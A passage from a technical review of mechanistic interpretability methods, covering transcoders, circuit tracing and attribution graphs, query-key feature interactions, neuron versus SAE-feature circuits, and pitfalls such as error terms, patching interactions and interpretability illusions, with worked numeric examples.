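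A prediction from the Python circuit gives stronger support. The circuit relies on features that detect repeated tokens. If the requested name has occurred before, the model predicts a value; otherwise, it predicts an error message. These features respond to any repetition, whether or not the name is a key. To test this, the researchers wrote a table in which the requested name appeared only as a value, so the right output was an error. Gemma 9B gave 66% probability to the first digit of a number and 8% to the start of the error message.

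The circuits in this work are sets of features without edges. They show which information the model needs at four depths, but not where or by what route the model computes it. This limitation is clearest on Wang and colleagues' task, in which the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Information about the name must persist from the first dictionary to the last, so the circuit needs a feature for it in all four, even where the layers in between don't change it. As a result, many of the circuit's features represent individual names.

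## How are feature paths followed through MLP layers and attention?

Marks and colleagues compute each edge weight from gradients on particular inputs, so the weight describes those inputs and may not hold for others. This is partly because an MLP layer's response to one feature depends on which other features are present, and partly because an attention head multiplies features at one position by features at another. Researchers avoid the MLP problem by replacing the MLP layers with sparse models, whose connections they can read from the weights. Their methods for attention are less complete.

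### Why an SAE edge through an MLP is local

Suppose one SAE decomposes the input of an MLP layer and another SAE decomposes its output. An upstream feature of strength z influences a downstream feature of strength z′ by way of thousands of neurons, here meaning the coordinates inside the layer. With y for the MLP's output, the gradient estimate of the influence is

z · ∂z′/∂z = z · (∂z′/∂y · ∂y/∂z)

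The factor ∂y/∂z depends on which neurons are on, and therefore on everything else in the residual stream. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(z + w − 2), where w is the strength of another feature. If z = 1 and w = 3, the neuron is on, and a small change in z changes its output by the same amount. If w = 0 instead, the neuron's input is −1 and a small change in z has no effect.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an upstream feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt may show that this feature activates a certain feature after the MLP, but it doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active without this effect. Averaging over many prompts gives the overall effect, but loses how much the link mattered on any one prompt.

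### A transcoder splits the edge into two parts

Their remedy is to put a transcoder in place of the MLP layer. It has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but training compares its output with the MLP layer's output instead of with its own input. Once the transcoder stands in for the MLP, the original neurons drop out of the calculation. Feature i in an earlier transcoder then contributes to feature j in a later one, at the same token, the amount

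zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where zᵢ is the earlier feature's strength, dᵢ its decoder vector and eⱼ the later feature's encoder vector. The bracket is the same for every input, and only zᵢ varies. If dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (1, 0.5), the fixed part is 1.0. The earlier feature then contributes 2 when its strength is 2, and nothing when it is off. The contribution goes to the input of the later feature's ReLU, so it has no visible effect if other contributions keep the total below zero.

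The fixed part measures how well the direction in which the earlier feature writes matches the direction in which the later one reads. It equals the lengths of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector times the cosine of the angle between them. This differs from the similarity of their decoder vectors, because two features can have nearly parallel decoder vectors and still have no fixed connection if the later one's encoder vector is orthogonal to the earlier one's decoder vector.

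The same calculation works for tokens. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda took the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature evidently responds to surnames. They could infer this without reading any text on which the feature was active.

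The accuracy of these paths depends on how well the transcoders imitate the MLP layers. On GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs in the trade-off between the number of active features and the damage to the model's next-token loss. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

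### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach to whole models by training cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each.

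Path length depends partly on the dictionary, and cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths than ordinary transcoders. Networks often amplify the same information in many layers, and ordinary transcoders need a separate feature for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in layer 1. But the longer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one hides. If the model really does this, the shorter path misrepresents the mechanism.

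The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same in about half of the test cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

Since half is too low for studying the original model, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They add an error term to each MLP output and freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to each position) and the layer norm denominators at their original values. On that prompt, the corrected model reproduces every activation and output exactly. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

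The nodes in the prompt's attribution graph are token embeddings, active features, error terms and candidate output tokens. An edge's weight is the source feature's strength times a connection weight, which is the sum of the direct link through the residual stream and all links through the frozen attention heads. Everything between two features is linear, so the weights of the edges into a feature add up to the input of its threshold function. These contributions add up, unlike the path effects in the earlier worked example, because the graph measures them before the threshold function and treats attention as a constant.

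Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one of them ends there. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these numbers, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

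B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A path of two edges with weights 0.5 and 0.4, for instance, adds 0.2 to a node's influence on the output. Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, two paths that cancel each other out both count as important.

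### How well the graphs predict interventions

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test the graph by changing features in the original model. They calculate the MLP outputs that the changed feature would produce over a range of layers, fix the outputs at those values, and recompute the later layers. They keep attention patterns frozen.

One test used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the sum, which meet near the output. Setting the features for a final 6 to the negative of their original strength suppressed the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

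Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also set each feature in the graph to zero, one at a time, and recorded the effect on downstream features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the changes in the two models' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

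These checks are weaker than they may seem because, with attention frozen, a direct edge follows from the decoder and encoder vectors, so an intervention is almost bound to confirm it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is whether the effects carry on to further features as predicted. In the case studies, they usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed the output too little. The graphs are therefore fairly good evidence of which features influence which over a few layers, but much poorer evidence of the size of effects far downstream.

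### Fixed weights between features that never meet

Connections that are the same for all inputs should, in principle, give a wiring diagram of the whole model. In a cross-layer transcoder, the fixed weight between two features is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between. This weight leaves out the paths through attention.

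The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some fixed weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from the 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together, so those weights have no effect on the network's behaviour on ordinary text.

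They therefore multiply the fixed weight Vᵢⱼ from feature i to feature j by a measure of co-activation:

adjusted weight = Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here a is a feature's strength and E is the average over many tokens. If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight between them is zero. Ranking connections this way made many more of them interpretable, though it also ranked some pairs with extremely small fixed weights highly. The adjustment also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always switches another off, the fixed weight between them is large and negative, but they are never active together, so the adjustment gives this important connection a weight of zero.

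Restricting the inputs works better. Among features active on two-digit additions, most fixed weights made sense. For example, a feature that promotes answers ending in 5 receives input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". These intermediate features are necessary because contributions to a feature add up. Suppose a feature received one contribution from each number and was active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total input over those two sums equals its total over 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would have to be active on at least one of these too. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from features for the separate numbers.

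### Reading SAE features from their weights

Fixed weights can also be used to study SAE features when no MLP layer lies in between. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared each feature's encoder vector with the token embeddings to see which tokens activate the feature. It also compared the decoder vector with the vectors that produce the logits to see which tokens the feature promotes. A feature counted as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in both spelling and embedding and the feature's scores were concentrated on few tokens.

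By the decoder measure, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B qualified, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, while the encoder measure showed the opposite trend. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to their embeddings, since Gemma, unlike Llama, uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the output. The shares depend on cutoffs they set by inspection, but the trend across layers stayed much the same when they varied the cutoffs.

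They then removed 100 semantic features per layer, one at a time, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic features of similar size active at the same position. This confirms that the weights predict an effect on the output, but the comparison is lenient because the non-semantic features' weights don't link them to that token.

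### Features that meet at one neuron

Transcoders remove the MLP neurons from the analysis. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) keeps them and measures how many features arrive at each. A crosscoder is a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. For each input and each neuron k, the study finds the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input. Any other feature j interacts with this dominant feature by the amount

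Iⱼ = (‖W_out,k‖ / N) · |uⱼ (W_in dⱼ)ₖ|

where uⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ its decoder vector, (W_in dⱼ)ₖ is what neuron k receives from that vector, W_out,k is the vector the neuron writes, and N is a normalising constant. The formula comes from a bound on the error one makes by pretending that each neuron responds only to its dominant feature.

The measure shows how much other input a neuron receives, not whether the features' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, if two features contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with no offset, the output is 4, exactly the sum, but the measure still counts the 1.

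The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to an average neuron. Penalizing all the other contributions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 92% with about 25% more reconstruction error. Keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the full feature set's performance with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder.

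The 10% figure suggests that edges through an MLP usually depend on several features, at least in a small model with a small dictionary. The 63% figure shows that the dictionary partly determines how often this happens. But a stronger penalty also damaged the full reconstruction, which at one setting preserved only half as much of the model's performance as before. So the single-feature description may be simple because the dictionary has lost some of what the layer computes.

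### The value route through an attention head

Information from another position reaches a feature only through attention heads. If W_OV is a head's output-value matrix (its value map followed by its output map), feature k at source position s contributes to feature l at target position t the amount

α_ts · f_k · (W_OV d_k) · e_l

where α_ts is the attention weight, f_k the strength of feature k, d_k its decoder vector and e_l the encoder vector of feature l. The product (W_OV d_k) · e_l is fixed, like the weight between two transcoder features, except that it depends on the head. If it is 0.5 and f_k is 2, the contribution is 0.8 at an attention weight of 0.8 and only 0.1 at a weight of 0.1.

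Circuit tracing includes this route but treats α_ts as given, so it sometimes leaves out the most important part of the explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that word.

### The query-key score is a sum of products

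The match between a query and a key is a score, the dot product of the two vectors. If an SAE writes the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, the score becomes

score = Σ_k Σ_l f_k f_l (W_Q d_k) · (W_K d_l) + terms for biases and errors

Here k runs over the features at the query position and l over those at the key position, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key maps. The head also divides by the square root of its dimension, which is left out here. The coefficient (W_Q d_k) · (W_K d_l) is another fixed relation between two features, but it multiplies the product of their strengths.

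Suppose a query feature has strength 2, a key feature has strength 3, and their coefficient is 0.5. The score is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. Setting the query feature to zero lowers it by 3. Setting the key feature to zero also lowers it by 3, and so does setting both to zero. The two single effects add up to −6, twice the joint effect. In general, changing the strengths by Δf_k and Δf_l changes the score by

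c f_l Δf_k + c f_k Δf_l + c Δf_k Δf_l

where c is the coefficient. In the example, the three terms are −3, −3 and +3. Single patches measure only the first two.

If both features start at zero and the patch would raise them to 2 and 3, each single patch has no effect, while the joint patch raises the score by 3. A search that patches one feature at a time would miss both. Integrated gradients, taken along a line that shrinks both features together, assign −1.5 to each. These values add up to the correct total, but the even split is a convention, since neither feature affects this term without the other.

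The head then converts its scores for all positions into attention weights with a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. If two positions have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. If a patch lowers the first score to 0, that position gets 27%. If a patch instead lowers both scores by the same amount, the weights do not change.

The coefficients depend only on weights, so a researcher can compute them for every pair of features without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng computed them for each layer's SAE features and the heads in the next layer. To imitate how positions compete for attention, they applied a softmax as though every feature were a separate token, which is artificial because real positions contain many features at once. They then looked for query features that would give more than 95% of a head's attention to ten key features,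 and for key features that attract unusually strong attention.

They found both kinds at every depth. Removing such a query feature on a real prompt changed the head's attention more than removing a comparable feature did, by a median factor of at least 43. For key features, the median factor was between 9 and 37. In most layers of the Gemma models, features tied to particular tokens were less involved in attention than the rest, so describing features by their tokens would overlook many of the features that most affect attention.

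### Why a head attends where it does

Anthropic added query-key products to its attribution graphs in July 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). For a given head and pair of positions, Kamath and colleagues list the terms of the attention score by size. To choose which heads to examine, they split each edge between positions into the contributions of each head.

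That split is impractical with transcoders because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The team therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may again hold only near one input.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that attend to "Sally" do so because of features at that word for "name of an aunt or uncle", along with a more general preference for names. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that contributed most to the edge, about 3–10% of all heads, and scaled down the aunt-or-uncle features in only those heads' keys. This is a form of path patching, with a feature as the sender and the heads' keys as the receivers. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and instead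 predicted generic names for aunts. When the researchers also froze the attention of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, evidently because other heads otherwise compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

A head can also combine several products at once. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" in the query matched features for "the token after Mary" in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. The cross terms between the two pairs were weak. The score depends on how the features pair up, so knowing only which ones were present would not be enough to predict it.

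Another example shows the importance of such pairings more clearly. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the colour is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. The banana and yellow features raise the attention score in the first group and lower it in the second, while the banana and red features do the opposite. The features that these heads carry over from "banana" are much the same in both cases. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

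Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. This is direct evidence that, at least in these examples, the network uses a relation between two features without first computing a separate feature for the right answer.

Kamath and colleagues present these as first case studies in a single model, and give no figure for how often the method succeeds. In a multiple-choice question, they found that heads attend to the option marked by "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option changes the answer. They could not fully trace how the model recognises the correct answer, because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions. The method also explains attention scores rather than attention weights, so if a head attends to one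 word because another word's score is low, the researcher has to find this by hand.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace causes through the attention softmax. They use the outputs of earlier components, projected onto the main directions of a head's query-key matrix, instead of dictionary features. They rank these pieces by integrated gradients on the attention weight, so a piece that raises all scores equally gets an attribution of zero. They then remove the pieces one by one until the weight falls below a threshold.

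On Wang and colleagues' name task, this gave circuits averaging 154 edges in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 for an older method that used a linear stand-in for the softmax. In Gemma-2-2B the average fell from 7,086 to 215. The new method also defines the pieces more narrowly, so the change in how it handles the softmax accounts for only part of the reduction. The smaller circuits are not necessarily readable. Labels written by a language model fitted 63% of the pieces better than chance in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma.

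### Finding query-key relations without a dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a relation they suspect a head of using and look for the part of its query and key spaces that encodes it. They collect queries q and keys k in two conditions, one where the two match in the chosen respect and one where they don't, with everything else kept the same as far as possible. They then compute

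ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

Whatever is the same in both conditions cancels out. A singular value decomposition of ΔC pairs directions in query space with directions in key space and orders the pairs by importance. The dimension of the relation is the number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the squared size of ΔC.

In tests on single attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both properties, as long as the head had enough dimensions to hold them. When it did not, the head stored the properties in overlapping directions and the method no longer separated them cleanly. Swapping the parts of two items' keys that encoded both properties moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less.

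In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out items of a given category, such as fruits, from a list. Each of five categories took up one dimension. Swapping the keys' components in this five-dimensional space moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, but not all of it, so these heads must also use something else.

Another experiment used prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and ask which box holds one of them. Attention heads can find the box by the object's position in the order or by its identity. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

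The method needs no dictionary, but it finds only relations that a researcher thought to test. Lee and colleagues point out that a property defined by such a contrast may not match the unit the model stores. The same doubt applies to the query-key products between SAE features. If object identity takes up nine or ten dimensions, a dictionary has to spread it over many features, and the coefficient for any one pair describes only part of the match.

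## Are feature circuits better than neuron circuits, and when do they mislead?

In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed far fewer features than neurons to explain subject-verb agreement. This result has been a main argument for patching features, but their neurons were coordinates of layer outputs and of the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using neurons inside the MLP layers. Their neuron circuits were about as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE features, so much of the earlier advantage seems to come from where Marks and colleagues took their neurons.

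### Neurons inside the MLP layer

The nonlinear function inside an MLP layer makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons, but the layer's final linear map then mixes them. Arora and colleagues therefore use the neurons just before this map instead of just after it.

The other change is the scoring method. Integrated gradients need several backward passes (ten in this study) and can be imprecise in deep models. Arora and colleagues use RelP, which needs only one. RelP runs the model forwards as usual, but in the backward pass it holds constant the attention weights and layer norm denominators, as circuit tracing does, and also the factor by which the MLP's nonlinear function scales each value.

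One nonlinear step remains, because Llama's MLP layers multiply two linear functions of the input to compute each neuron. As with a query-key score, the separate effects of the two factors add up to twice the product, so RelP halves the gradient at every such product. Otherwise, a path's score would double at each MLP layer it crossed.

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and the four types of agreement sentence from Marks and colleagues, with 300 pairs of sentences for finding each circuit and 40 other pairs for testing it. The SAEs had eight features per activation dimension, and an SAE circuit could include error terms. Besides faithfulness, the researchers measured completeness, the share of performance left when they ablate only the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

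With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, though SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller. RelP closed that gap, with about 200 neurons giving nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. It helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and SAEs on the residual stream not at all. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neurons inside the MLP again did much better than MLP outputs and came close to the SAEs.

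The score distribution helps explain the difference. Scores for neurons inside the MLP have a wider spread, so a few large ones account for more of the effect. These high-scoring neurons also occur at all depths, whereas the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers.

The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The nodes in each comparison come from one place in the network, so the attention heads run normally whether the nodes are MLP neurons or SAE features on MLP outputs. This keeps the comparison fair. But agreement with a distant subject requires moving information between positions, and neither kind of circuit shows how the heads do this.

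Arora and colleagues also scored the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, up to 500,000 per example, and kept the strongest. RelP did best when they stopped the gradient at intermediate MLP layers, so that each edge's score counted only the direct effect. It then reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, which is too many to read in a diagram. This tests the edges only indirectly, because faithfulness depends on which neurons remain, and a neuron drops out only when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

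### What remains of the case for features

A circuit's size matters mainly because people have to read it. In a case study, Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a circuit of 257 neurons. They selected 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that Anthropic researchers had found with transcoder features in a different model.

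Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that some neurons have an interpretable role, but this explanation covers less than a tenth of the circuit.

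Single neurons can also be hard to label. One neuron in the agreement circuits has positive values on the English pronoun "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe neurons. They don't measure whether people understand SAE features more easily than neurons, and their size comparison covers only one kind of task and leaves out transcoders.

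The case for features therefore rests on readability, which this comparison did not test. Neurons need no extra training and have no reconstruction error, so a dictionary is worth using only if a researcher expects it to improve understanding enough to make up for its errors.

### Error terms

The most obvious problem is the error term. Suppose patching an activation changes the output measure by 5, with 3 coming from the features and 2 from the error term. A circuit that includes the error term can score 100% on faithfulness even though only 60% of the effect passes through features a person can interpret. If the circuit leaves out the error term, its score is lower because the 2 is missing.

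Removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged the circuits of Marks and colleagues, and error terms blocked Ameisen and colleagues when they tried to trace a refusal. Better dictionaries leave smaller errors, but there may be a limit. *Beyond a Bag of Features*, a study discussed below, cites evidence from Engels, Riggs and Tegmark that part of the activation is not a linear sum of features. If so, adding more feature directions would not remove the whole error.

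### Features that matter on only some prompts

A circuit can also leave out features that the dictionary did find, because features are usually selected by their average effect. A feature with an effect of 5 on 2% of the prompts has an average effect of 0.1, so it ranks below a feature with an effect of 0.2 on every prompt.

This happens on a simple spelling task, where the prompt lists a few words with their first letters and ends with "Elephant has the first letter:". The output measure is the logit of "E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. In a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with an SAE on the residual stream at layer 5, two features have by far the highest average gradient scores over 5,000 such prompts. A very small circuit would keep only these two, but on about 20% of the prompts, some other feature has the highest score.

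The features that take over are not close variants of the two main features, so a researcher could not find them by searching near those two. Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature in only 6% of these cases, even though nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary pass this very low threshold.

These features may be backups that act when the main features do not. They may also result from feature absorption, in which a narrow feature, such as one for "elephant", switches on in place of the general feature for words beginning with E. Neither explanation is established. The scores are also gradient estimates for one layer and one letter, and the test does not include building a circuit and ablating everything outside it. Computing a separate circuit for each prompt would avoid the averaging but produce thousands of circuits to compare.

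### Interactions that single patches hide

Even an exact patch on a single prompt gives an ambiguous answer, because the effect of a component can depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate this dependence from the component's own effect. Let Y(r, c) be the output when the component under test has its value from input c and everything else runs on input r. With o for the original input and o′ for its counterpart, they define

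NIE = Y(o, o) − Y(o, o′)

PIE = Y(o′, o) − Y(o′, o′)

INT = NIE − PIE

Ordinary activation patching measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), apart from the sign. To measure the pure indirect effect (PIE), the researcher reverses the patch, inserting the original value into a run on the counterpart. The interaction (INT) is the difference between the two effects.

Suppose a component and the rest of the network each contribute 2 on the original input and 0 on the counterpart. If the output is ReLU(sum − 3), it is 1 when both contributions are present and 0 otherwise. The NIE is then 1, the PIE is 0 and the interaction is 1. If the output is instead the sum capped at 2, either contribution alone is enough to produce the full output. The NIE is then 0, the PIE is 2 and the interaction is −2, so ordinary patching would miss the component.

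The interaction grows with the change in the component, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature of the computation that follows. When the output is a smooth function of the residual stream,

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and in its bypass, and H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives averaged over the region between the four runs. If the later computation is linear, H̄ is zero and there is no interaction.

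Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects exactly for every attention head on several tasks. If interactions did not matter, the two measures would rank the heads in the same order. For GPT-2 small, the rank correlations were:

| Task | Correlation between NIE and PIE rankings |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| Wang and colleagues' name task, with the names swapped | 0.919 |
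| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | 0.513 |
| Name task, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In larger GPT-2 models, the figure fell to 0.15 for the name task with unrelated names and to 0.10 for the spans of years. Agreement sentences differ from their counterparts in a single word, which keeps the changes small. Interactions therefore distort the ranking of heads least on agreement, the standard test for feature circuits, so good results on it may not carry over to other tasks.

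Some common benchmarks also hide the problem. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs because the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component they patched.

In the name task, interactions explain why ordinary patching gives misleading results for several heads. Head 9.9, one of the name movers, has the largest PIE (2.575), but an interaction of −2.281 reduces its NIE to 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank 4–12 by PIE but 15–128 by NIE.

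Ranking by PIE does not solve the problem. All nine heads that detect repetition or pass on information about earlier tokens rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one does by PIE. No name repeats in the counterpart sentence, so these heads have nothing to detect when the researcher inserts their original values.

Further interactions appear when several components change together. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 once it is ablated. Faithfulness measures their effect only while the circuit is intact, and measuring each head's effect separately would not reveal the reversal either.

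These interactions also complicate the explanation of the backup heads. Knocking out the name movers barely changed the effect of three of the four backup heads that resemble them, so those three were not acting as backups. Head 10.2's effect did rise as expected, from 0.05 to 0.31.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring interactions as a diagnostic, since removing them all would require a search over combinations. They measured only attention heads, so we don't know how large the interactions between features are. Changing one feature usually moves an activation less than replacing a whole head's output, which should make each interaction smaller. But a circuit of 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so small interactions could add up.

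### Patches that open a dormant route

A patch along a direction can change the output in exactly the expected way even though the network doesn't use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen. To patch along a direction v of length one, a researcher replaces only the activation's component along v:

patched activation = a + (v · a′ − v · a) v

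where a is the activation on the input being run and a′ its value on the other input. Such a patch changes the output only if v differs between the two inputs and later layers respond to it. The trouble is that v may get these two properties from unrelated directions. One may differ between the inputs but have no influence on the output, which makes it disconnected. The other can influence the output but has the same value on both inputs, which makes it dormant. If v is halfway between them, the difference along the disconnected direction drives a change along the dormant one.

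For example, suppose a tiny network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output is always x. The first hidden value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries x to the output.

If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for x = 5, even though the third hidden value, which normally determines the output, is still 1.

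The risk is greatest for methods that search for a direction by its effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as desired. Makelov and colleagues used it on GPT-2 small and found a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to encode a name's position, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the name task. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. An MLP has more neurons than output coordinates, so many combinations of neurons have no effect on its output and can serve as the disconnected part of such a direction.

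Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect when patching facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it. In the residual stream, which the team considers less prone to the problem, DAS did find a direction for the name's position that passed their further checks of how the model uses it.

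Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagree with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the phenomenon as a fact about distributed representations, not an illusion. Activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and these directions need not all influence the next step, so even a genuine feature can have a disconnected part.

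They argue that the test for illusions rejects sound directions. The test removes the disconnected part of v and checks whether patching along the rest still works. In the tiny network, the sound direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5, so the sound direction would be misclassified as an illusion.

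The result in this example depends on the length of the remaining vector. The patching formula requires a length of one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. The test then fails in another way, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes. This network has a single output, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same vector.

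Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP directions produced the expected answer in only 0.0–4.2% of patched runs, while the model itself solves 91.6% of the examples. Makelov and colleagues relied on the change in logit difference, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues conclude that DAS failed to find any relevant structure in the MLP layers. That weakens the claim that these directions convincingly imitate a feature, but the tiny network still shows that a successful patch alone doesn't prove that the network uses a direction.

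SAE features should be less prone to this problem than DAS directions. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations rather than to change the output, so its training doesn't select for dormant routes. A decoder vector can still have a dormant part by accident, and scaling a feature far beyond its usual range makes that part matter more.

### Unstable sets of active features

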